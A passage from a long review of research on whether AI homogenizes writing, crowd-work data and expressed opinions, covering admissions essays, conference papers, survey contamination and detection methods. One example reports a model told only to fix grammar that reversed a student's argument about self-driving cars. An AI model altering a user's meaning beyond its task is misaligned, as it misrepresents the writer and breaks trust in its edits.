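After the release, the words in the essays became more varied, but the sentences within each essay expressed less varied ideas, and whole essays became more alike in meaning. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, so they are less likely to have picked the pattern out of many possible ones. *Impersonal Statements*, the first version of the study, had found the same pattern among 83,160 applicants.

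Three controlled experiments, which included some of the applicants from the main study, found that using AI produces this combination. In people's own writing, varied words tend to go with varied ideas, but in the models' writing that link was weaker or reversed, which may explain the effect. Adam Green, one of the researchers, discusses the link in a New York Times essay, reposted in beSpacific's *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.’s Effects on Creativity*. He argues that people search for words using the same brain networks that connect ideas, so an unusual phrase has usually been a sign of an unusual thought, whereas a chatbot can produce the phrase without the thought.

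Suppose ten applicants each write about a sports injury that taught them not to give up. Writing alone, most of them might say that they "kept going". With a chatbot's help, one writes "persevered", another "showed tenacity" and a third "discovered resilience". The number of different words rises, but all ten essays still make the same point.

Readers make a similar mistake. Raters judged the essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, even when they considered many essays together. According to the analysis, this was because the more varied wording outweighed the loss of variety in ideas. The result makes it less likely that readers will mark down AI-assisted work once they have seen enough of it to notice the overlap.

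Admissions officers may judge differently. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to one selective US university from 2020 to 2024. Applicants whose essays were estimated to contain more AI text were less likely to be admitted than others with similar grades and test scores. These applicants may have differed in other ways, so the essays may not be the reason.

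Lee and colleagues also found that the essays of poorer and richer applicants became more alike in word length, vocabulary and complexity. They counted applicants as poorer if the university had waived their application fee. The averages of the two groups converged, but the essays within each group could have remained as varied as before.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

Scientific papers appear to contradict a general convergence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, since 1982. Papers for the 2024 conference were due in September 2023, so the researchers treat 2024 as the first year in which AI could have had a wide effect.

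Vocabulary within papers became 19% more varied from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026, after adjusting for length. Kosch and colleagues conclude that the prose did not homogenize. But their measure tracks the variety of words within each paper, and in the admissions essays that kind of variety increased while ideas converged.

Their one direct test of overlap between papers counts shared phrases. For each year, they repeatedly drew 25 papers, cut each to its first 2,000 words, and calculated the share of distinct four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers. The share was 0.37–0.41% in the decade or so up to 2020, rose to 0.42–0.45% in 2021–2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026.

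AI probably doesn't explain this small rise, which began three years too early and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest. The measure can't detect shared ideas expressed in different words, so it is evidence only that the papers' phrasing has not converged much. Boilerplate can also distort it. An early version of the analysis showed a false decline in shared phrasing because the publisher's copyright notice appeared in the text of most papers from 2020 but few from 2019.

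The papers' style did change. Given one paper from 2024–2026 and one from the three years before, a program that saw only the frequencies of words such as "of", "while" and "across" would correctly pick the later one 86% of the time. When the researchers repeated the test around 2014, the figure was 58%. A field's writing can therefore change noticeably without its papers becoming much more alike.

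### Words that AI favours

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, studied how words that AI overuses have spread in the news. He gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020–2021 and compared its endings with the originals. The comparison identified the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most in each language.

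Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the words that the model overused became 15.1% more common in the news on average, while a comparison set that it did not overuse became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose in 26 of the 34 languages, including by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese. The model also overused words with similar meanings in different languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among its most overused words in 24 languages.

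The spread of a word can make texts more or less alike, depending on how common it already is. If a share *p* of articles contains the word, the chance that exactly one of two random articles contains it is

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When the share of articles containing a word rises from 2% to 10%, the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen articles uses it rises from 3.9% to 18%. The chance that both use it also rises, from 0.04% to 1%. A measure of shared vocabulary would therefore show convergence, while a measure of differences would show divergence. The word's further spread reduces the differences only once more than half the articles contain it. Juzek notes that his results do not show languages becoming more similar overall, and cites a study of English news in which AI-style vocabulary increased without clear evidence of homogenization.

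In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from archive snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. A detection program found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages from July 2026. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but that figure covers only pages that carry a date in their code, which are 10–15% of the total and may not be typical of the web.

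On the dated pages, uses of 27 AI-typical words and phrases rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. Em dashes roughly doubled, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. The AI-typical vocabulary reached its present level by early 2024, but em dashes only began to increase in 2025.

Counts of individual words can also be misleading because AI's word use and people's reactions to it change. In the CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, much as it did in podcasts. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 1.23. Someone who counted only "delve" might think that AI's influence had ended.

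The table separates the studies that measure similarity from those that measure only the spread of words.

| Study | What it measures | Does it measure similarity between texts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues | How much complexity varies between texts | Yes, in style | More alike |
| Moon and colleagues | How much essays differ in meaning | Yes, in ideas | More alike |
| Lee and colleagues | Average style of two income groups | Only between groups | Averages closer |
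| Kosch and colleagues | Phrases that papers share | Yes, in wording | Small rise, gone by 2026 |
| Juzek | Frequency of AI-favoured words | No | Higher in most languages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Signs of AI writing and AI-typical words | No | Higher |

Even if AI-written pages are very alike, they may raise the average similarity of a large collection only a little. In the multilingual study by Davey and colleagues, one model's answers to the same request were 0.20 more similar to each other than different people's answers were. If one model wrote 35% of a collection and people wrote the rest, about 12% of pairs would consist of two AI texts. If all other pairs were only as similar as two human texts, the average similarity would rise by about 0.025. With 10% AI texts, it would rise by only 0.002.

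### Towards whose style

If writing converges, some people have to change more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* with 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave.

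The researchers randomly chose some participants in each country to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed. The suggested answers were often Western. Pizza and sushi were among the most common suggestions for the writer's favourite food, and Christmas was among the most common for their favourite festival. Participants could press the tab key to accept a suggestion or keep typing.

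Agarwal and colleagues report that AI suggestions made essays more alike within each country and made Indian participants write more like Americans. Besides choosing Western foods more often, Indians who had suggestions described their own food and festivals more as an outsider might. On average, Indians took 53% of their text from the AI and Americans took 42%. Both groups wrote faster with it, but Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

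Random assignment provides good evidence that the suggestions caused these changes. The participants may all have moved towards the model's habits, which are closer to American ones. Unlike a chatbot, the tool didn't let Indian participants ask for something different, although its suggestions did adapt once a text had an Indian context.

One supporting result could easily be due to chance. Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts and Americans in 59.4%, which the researchers take as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. But this is a gap of only four percentage points between 144 Indian and 116 American texts. The researchers' significance test compares 100 random resamples of the data from each country, which can make even a chance difference look significant.

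In the rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues, the programs used to predict authors' traits more often classified the author of a polished text as older, male, a Democrat and less empathetic. The shifts were large for party (1.35 standard deviations) and age (1.09), and smaller for gender (0.37) and empathy (0.35). The programs for age, gender and party were trained on speeches in Congress dating back to the 1870s, so these results show which politicians the polished speeches resemble and may reveal little about other writers.

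According to Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*, essays written entirely by AI resembled those of private-school applicants more than those of public-school applicants. In Lee and colleagues' data, poorer applicants used shorter words than richer ones in 2020. By 2024, poorer and richer applicants whose essays showed signs of AI use no longer differed in word length, though the poorer applicants' vocabulary was still less varied.

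Some writers may welcome this convergence. *Opinion paper*, an article on AI and the statistical study of science, reports that the growing complexity of research abstracts comes mainly from authors who are not native English speakers. AI may help them meet a standard that reviewers already expected, which could make science fairer to them but also make its prose more uniform.

### How much of the change AI caused

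The rewriting and admissions experiments show that AI can make writing more similar. It is harder to tell how much of the change in published writing AI caused, because other things changed over the same years.

Many US universities made test scores optional during the pandemic, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. Lee and colleagues name both changes as reasons for caution about their results, and both could also have affected the essays Moon and colleagues studied. Moon and colleagues found the strongest changes among minority applicants, who may have used AI more but may also have changed what they wrote about after the ruling. Their experiments tested how AI changes an essay, so they can't show which explanation accounts for the changes in a particular year's essays.

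Some changes began too early for AI to have started them. The research abstracts were already becoming more alike in complexity before ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues date the shift towards longer words at CHI to 2021 or 2022, and CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021. They conclude that AI sped up an existing trend. On most of their measures, the shift from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026 was larger than any earlier comparable shift at CHI. This fits their conclusion but does not rule out other causes.

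**Changes in who writes** can reduce variety even if no individual changes style. For any set of texts by several groups of writers,

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages

Suppose a forum has two equally large groups of writers with average complexity scores of 4 and 6, and a variance of 1 within each group. The difference between the averages adds another 1, so the total variance is 2. If one group leaves, the total falls to 1, although everyone who remains writes exactly as before. Newcomers with a different style could raise the variance.

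Changes in the mix of authors or sources could affect the results of most of the published-writing studies. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many authors must have been new. Following the same authors over time would remove this problem, but Kosch and colleagues did not do so. Juzek could not control for which news sites supplied the sentences in each year, and suggests that changes in those sites may explain some of the falls measured in languages such as Persian and Japanese.

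Errors in detecting AI text affect some findings more than others. Binoculars detects AI text by its predictable wording, and several of the complexity features also depend on how predictable a text's words are. If human writing became more predictable for some other reason, both measures could change together. Sourati and colleagues reply that one measures how much of the text looks AI-written and the other how much texts differ from each other. This distinction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Their comparison of trends before and after ChatGPT's release does not use the detector, so detection errors cannot explain the decline in variety itself.

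False alarms explain only a small part of the rise on the web. The program Bestvater and colleagues used flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 10% in July 2026. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a second program from the same company, and the two programs classified 96% of them the same way. Lee and colleagues' method estimated that 3–5% of the text in the admissions data was AI-written even before applicants had ChatGPT, so its 2024 estimates of 8% for richer applicants and 10% for poorer ones probably overstate actual use. Detectors can also miss AI's influence. Binoculars works best on text that is mostly AI-written, and no detector can identify a writer who has picked up a chatbot's style and writes that way unaided.

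## What AI use by crowd workers does to the data they supply

Crowd work consists of small paid tasks that people do online, such as labelling pictures, summarizing texts, answering surveys or taking part in experiments. Researchers and companies post the tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. People used to call Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence", because customers sent requests to a computer and got back answers that a person had produced.

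Crowd workers can now have a chatbot do their tasks. How much this matters depends on the task. When a company asks workers whether a picture shows a dog, differences between their answers are mostly mistakes, and it can take the majority answer, but in an opinion survey the differences are part of the result. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that researchers who use crowd work assume that workers' contributions are diverse and independent.

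AI use by crowd workers can also bias research on homogenization. Doshi and Hauser, among others, recruited their participants on Prolific. If people in a human-only group secretly use AI, their texts will probably be more alike, and the experiment will underestimate AI's effect.

### Summaries from 2023

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of how many crowd workers use AI. The researchers repeated a task from 2019 in which people shortened the abstracts of medical papers. The original task was designed to study how information gets lost as people pass it on, so it needed human summaries. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 46 usable summaries of about 100 words, for $1 each.

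The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on human summaries from 2019 and summaries by ChatGPT. It sorted test summaries with 99% accuracy. Of the 46 new summaries, it rated 21 (46%) as at least 50% likely to be AI-written and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The two ends of the often-quoted 33–46% range therefore differ only in the cut-off used. Because the sample is so small, the confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

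About a month later, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that 33–35% of the summaries were AI-written. Copy-and-paste records support the classifier, which labelled 55% of the summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, but only 9% when the worker had not. The instructions in both studies did not mention AI, so the workers who used it were not breaking a rule.

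The researchers then randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging AI use. They asked some workers to summarize the abstract "in your own words" and explicitly told others not to use ChatGPT or other AI. Some saw the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text, and others couldn't copy or paste. The table shows the classifier's estimate of AI use in each group.

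| | Ordinary page | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct instruction combined with either obstacle cut estimated use by more than 40%. The softer request alone had no significant effect. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was also unreliable. The researchers identified 31 workers as almost certainly having used it, because they finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

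### Whether AI made the summaries more alike

Veselovsky and colleagues compared the summaries using the homogeneity score from Padmakumar and He's essay study. It finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. A common version of the score is

score = 2 × (words in the shared series) / (words in text A + words in text B)

For example, "the diet lowered weight in adults" and "the new diet slightly lowered weight in adults" share six words in the same order. The texts have six and eight words, so the score is (2 × 6)/(6 + 8) = 12/14, or 0.86.

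Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written scored 45.6% on average, compared with 27.1% for those it labelled as human-written. The AI-labelled summaries also kept more of the original's key terms about the participants, treatments and outcomes (40.1% against 31.2%). The version of the paper published in 2025 adds a comparison based on embeddings, in which the AI-labelled summaries were also more alike (91.4 against 87.4).

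These figures don't show how much AI use changed the summaries, because workers chose whether to use it. Those who did may have written more conventional summaries even without it.

The classifier may also have exaggerated the gap, because it selects texts that share a pattern. Suppose nobody had used AI, and some feature of the summaries followed a bell curve with a variance of 1. The third of the summaries closest to the average would have a variance of only 0.06, compared with 1.47 among the rest. The real classifier selected texts for signs of ChatGPT, not for being average, but it could still have labelled typical human summaries as AI-written and unusual AI summaries as human. Random errors would have narrowed the gap by mixing the two groups.

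Because the requests and obstacles were randomly assigned, they allow a fairer test of whether AI makes summaries more alike. If it does, the groups that used it less should have produced more varied summaries. In the 2025 version, none of the requests or obstacles had a significant effect on how similar the summaries were.

But the study had little chance of detecting one. If AI use fully explains the 18.5-point gap, cutting use from 27.6% to 15.9% would lower the average score over all pairs by only about one point, because the share of pairs in which both summaries are AI-written would fall from 7.6% to 2.5%. The drop would be about two points if pairs with one human and one AI summary score halfway between the others. With about 80 workers per group, spread over 16 abstracts, the researchers could easily have missed a change of that size.

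The difference is in the same direction as in the controlled experiments on AI-assisted writing, but 18.5 points is not a good estimate of AI's effect. The high accuracy of the Mechanical Turk classifier is also some evidence that ChatGPT's summaries were similar to one another, as Veselovsky and colleagues argue, but a few recurring phrases might have been enough for the classifier to identify them.

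Workers whom the researchers told not to use AI kept 5.8% fewer key terms in their summaries, perhaps because they avoided reusing phrases from the abstract in case this looked like cheating. A customer who wants only informative summaries may therefore prefer to allow AI. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* suggests that researchers consider whether they need data that represent human behaviour and whether the diversity of people's responses matters. AI use does the most harm when both are true.

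### Open-ended survey answers

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that 34% of the Prolific users they surveyed said they had used AI to help them answer open-ended survey questions. About 800 people took part, according to Zulkey (2024) in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. Fewer than a tenth used AI very often, and the most common reason for using it was needing help to express their thoughts.

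To find out how AI might change survey data, the researchers compared human answers from three studies carried out before ChatGPT's release with answers they generated using AI models. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, above all when they described social groups, and their language was more neutral and abstract. People wrote more concretely and emotionally, and some described Black Americans, Democrats or Republicans in dehumanizing terms. Janet Xu told Zulkey that if employees used AI to answer a workplace survey about diversity, managers might conclude that discrimination was not a problem.

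The comparison used simulated answers, not the ones the 34% had submitted. It therefore shows what could happen if workers let a model answer for them. It probably overstates the effect of lighter help, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint may still submit a complaint.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 American crowd workers, in five groups of about 50, how they felt about drones collecting data on them. The surveys ran in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or who pasted text at least once for every open-ended question. In the basic five-minute survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

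When people described how drone operators should handle their data, the suspected AI answers were more alike than the others, with an average embedding similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347. But they also covered more themes, with a median of four per answer compared with one. Of the participants whose answers were flagged, 11.1% wanted their data deleted, compared with 29.6% of the other participants.

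Another question asked whom people would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, but only one of the other 153 did. The unflagged participants most often chose someone they knew, such as a relative who had died.

These differences may have causes other than AI. The percentages Xu and Malkin report imply that 41 of the 46 flagged participants were on Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 were on Prolific, so comparing flagged with unflagged participants is nearly the same as comparing the two platforms. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been answering repeatedly. The flagged answers were also much longer (a median of 31 words against 12), which can raise embedding similarity by itself. A comparison of flagged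 and unflagged people on the same platform, with answers of similar length, would be more convincing.

### Why estimates range from 1% to 84%

One reason is the detection method. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four models to pick out AI-written answers in seven surveys. Four of the surveys date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the answers the models flagged in them were almost certainly false alarms. We can use these to correct the results for the three surveys from 2023 and 2024:

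share written by AI = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The formula assumes that the model catches every AI-written answer and raises false alarms equally often in all surveys.

| Model used as a detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–2024 surveys | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 39% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 56% | 25% |
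| GPT-4 | 42% | 54% | 20% |

Much of the disagreement between the models disappears after the correction. The uncertainty is still large, because GPT-3.5's false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 14% across the 2021 surveys, which covered other topics and partly used other sources of participants. The researchers also tried flagging only answers that closely matched ones they had generated themselves. At the strictest setting, with a simple prompt, this method marked 2% of the later answers as AI-written. It raised hardly any false alarms but presumably missed most AI text.

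Detectors do even worse when people use AI less obviously. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that the best detectors worked well on answers written entirely by AI and less well on human answers that AI had revised. They did little better than chance when AI imitated one person throughout a survey.

Records of typing avoid some of these problems but have their own. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something, though some may only have been looking up a word. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) used a stricter test. A program recorded the typing of 928 Prolific participants and flagged those who had pasted text or pressed too few keys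 for the length of their answers. The researchers then checked by hand whether the flagged participants could have typed their answers. They concluded that about 9% of all participants had probably used AI or got their answers from elsewhere, despite measures to deter this.

The longest record comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the 712,930 submissions these workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over the period. However, 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission.

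Both figures can be right because each worker made about 1,750 submissions on average, so even someone who rarely used ChatGPT would probably have used it for at least one. A few workers used it much more, and the top 5% accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The table shows how much the estimates depend on what researchers count.

| Study | Platform and date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
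| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries that look AI-written | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, published 2025 | People who say they have ever used AI for open-ended answers | 34% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, mid-2025 | People flagged in one survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, mid-2025 | People flagged in one survey | 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Prolific, mid-2025 | People whose answers don't match their typing | About 9% |
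| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% |

How often workers use AI also depends on the task. Summarizing a medical abstract is hard for a person and easy for a chatbot, but many of the submissions Sehgal and colleagues counted probably gave workers little reason to use one. Their 1% is the best estimate for Prolific work as a whole, but a researcher who asks for long written answers should expect more AI use. The figure counts only ChatGPT, although 76.5% of these workers used another chatbot more than once a month. However, the study chose weekly ChatGPT users, which may have raised the figure. In more than half of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT helped with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or a preference.

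Researchers' impressions are a poor guide to how many answers are affected. Of the 100 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed at least one case of AI use, and the most experienced were more likely to have done so. Of these 44, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the flagged participants took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes against 6), although the difference was not statistically significant.

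### Programs that answer whole surveys

Someone could also have an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, complete an entire survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that people who warn about AI in surveys confuse this with asking a chatbot for help. They also distinguish completing one survey from the much harder task of maintaining a believable account on a platform for months.

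*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It detected automated answers from 11–16% of Mechanical Turk respondents and at most 1% elsewhere. These answers looked more like the output of older scripts than of language models. Scripts that click at random add noise, which can make a group look more divided rather than more alike.

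Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Rothschild and one of his co-authors also have ties to Prolific. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that AI agents could complete surveys undetected, told Retraction Watch that outsiders couldn't check the result because Prolific had not given them access to the detector. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) argue the opposite, that agents are already corrupting survey data, and give the example of an agent writing fluently about a shampoo it has never used.

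### What AI answers do to a study of disagreement

An invented example shows how AI answers could distort a survey. Suppose people rate a policy on a scale where their answers average 0 and have a variance of 1. Then AI answers replace 30% of these at random. The AI answers resemble one another closely, with a variance of 0.1, and are slightly more favourable, with an average of 0.5. If *s* is the share of AI answers and *d* is the difference between the two averages,

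total variance = (1 − *s*) × human variance + *s* × AI variance + *s*(1 − *s*) × *d*²

With these numbers, the total is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.78. The table also shows the result for other shares of AI answers. In its last column, both sets of answers are assumed to follow bell curves, and strong opponents are people who answer below −1.

| Share of AI answers | Average answer | Total variance | Strong opponents |
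|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 9% | 0.045 | 0.94 | 14% |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 3% |

A researcher who compared the 30% case with an uncontaminated survey from 2021 would conclude that disagreement had fallen by about a fifth, although nobody had changed their mind. Nearly a third of the strong opponents would be missing from the data. The distortion would be negligible at 1%, the rate Sehgal and colleagues found across Prolific, but at 80%, close to Xu and Malkin's figure for Mechanical Turk, the survey would mostly record the model's answers.

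Recruiting more people would not help, because the new answers would contain the same share of AI text. The survey would also look more precise than it should. The margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so in the 30% case it would be about 12% too small.

Differences between groups can shrink as well. If supporters of two parties average −1 and +1, and AI answers averaging 0.5 replace 30% of the answers in each party, the averages become −0.55 and 0.85. The gap falls from 2 to 1.4. If one party's supporters use AI more than the other's, that also affects how far each average shifts. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that Republicans were more likely to report using AI, as were men, Black participants, college graduates and newcomers to Prolific.

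AI answers can also make a group look more divided than it is. In the 30% case, if their average were more than about 1.13 away from the human average, they would form a separate cluster and push the total variance above 1.

Researchers can introduce error when they try to remove AI answers. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 14 treated close similarity between workers' answers as a sign of it, and 25 had excluded suspected answers. But people who agree also give similar answers, so excluding answers because they are alike makes the workers look more divided than they are. Typing records are a better basis for exclusion in a study of disagreement, because they don't depend on what the answer says.

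## Whether AI narrows the opinions people express and hold

AI-written survey answers can make people seem to agree more than they do. Whether AI actually makes people agree more is a separate question, and discussions of it often run together four claims:

- Language models' answers cover a narrow range of opinions.
- AI help changes the opinion that a text expresses.
- AI help changes what people believe.
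- Beliefs across a population become less varied.

Each claim can be true without the next. Writers may reject a model's opinion or submit a text they don't fully agree with. Even if AI changes what people believe, they could all move in the same direction and still disagree as much as before. Only the last claim is about how much people's beliefs differ, and most of the evidence concerns the other three.

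### The opinions in models' answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew opinion polls with those of 60 US demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' answers about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

A model's answers could be as varied as the public's and still lean a different way, so this mismatch does not by itself show narrowness. One result does suggest narrowness, because a model trained on human feedback approved of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while Americans were divided about him. The models in this study are now several generations old.

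Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested seven newer models from seven developers on 100 questions from real ChatGPT conversations. The questions covered subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Yao collected 20 answers to each question, used another model to split the answers into single opinions, and calculated the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

Telling a model to answer as someone with a particular job, such as a primary school teacher, made its opinions more varied. This one-sentence instruction increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of four other simple changes. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives each made almost no difference. When Yao added a name, age, race and location to the job, three models gave less varied opinions than with the job alone, possibly because such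 details call up stereotypes.

Yao also had groups of five simulated people discuss each question over three rounds. When the simulated people answered separately, detailed life stories raised the number of different kinds of opinion by 46%. In the group discussions, the same life stories raised it by only 15%, so seeing one another's answers seems to have made the models converge.

The study has no human answers, so it shows what makes a model's opinions more varied but not whether they are narrower than people's. Its main measure also counts differences within a single answer. When a model was given no role, its 20 answers to a question contained about 338 opinions, or 17 each. If all 20 answers listed the same 17 points for and against a policy, they would still score as fairly diverse. Studies that include people provide better evidence of narrowness. They have found that different models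 often give the same answers and describe social groups more uniformly than people do.

### The opinion a text expresses

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 27 used it heavily and 28 had it write little or none of their essay. A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI.

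People chose how much to use the model, so the comparison was not randomized. Those without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a chatbot write their essay. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays failed to convey the users' actual opinions. Checking this would require knowing what each person thought before writing, but the questionnaires were about AI, creativity and writing preferences.

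A rise in neutral essays can also count as more or less variety, depending on the measure. Suppose that without AI, 40% of essays argue for, 40% argue against and 20% are neutral. A 68.9% rise in neutral essays would bring their share to about 34% and leave about 33% on each side. The essays would then be spread more evenly across the three positions, so the effective number of positions would rise from 2.9 to 3.0. But if "against" counts as −1, "neutral" as 0 and "for" as 1, the variance would fall from 0.80 to 0.66, because fewer essays would be at the extremes.

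Abdulhai and colleagues also tested what happens when people write first and use AI only for editing. They had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with comments from an expert. In the embeddings, the students' own revisions had changed the essays' meaning slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and all three models moved the essays in much the same direction.

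A model could alter an argument even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku's version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that the edits moved essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples rather than counting the essays that changed sides. Some of the shared shift in the embeddings may also reflect a change in style. When the models made general revisions, for example, they cut pronouns by 40–60%.

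In the same paper, Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. A detection program had classified 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had received one human and one AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average, and they focused less on clarity and more on whether others could reproduce the work. Because each pair of reviews covered the same paper, differences between papers can't explain these results. But reviewers who use AI to write their reviews may be more lenient or less careful anyway.

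AI help can make opinions look more extreme rather than milder. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in the UK write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the person's rating of the proposal, a list of their reasons or their full text, and the person could edit the result. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. They judged the opinions in the AI-assisted paragraphs to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

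The two studies' results probably differ because the models received different input. The models in the British study received the writer's position and had to express it, while people in the essay experiment could ask the chatbot an open question and use its balanced reply. AI help may therefore make a text more neutral when the user supplies no opinion and more one-sided when the user does.

If AI makes supporters of a policy sound more supportive and opponents more opposed, the positions in a collection of texts move further apart. But in other respects, the writers came to seem more alike. Readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell 15%, from 24.1 to 20.5 points, partly because AI helped the least confident-sounding writers most.

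Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. They disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not make them edit more. Röttger and colleagues more than halved the effect by having the model write several versions and choosing the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, so developers may have little reason to adopt this remedy.

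### What people believe afterwards

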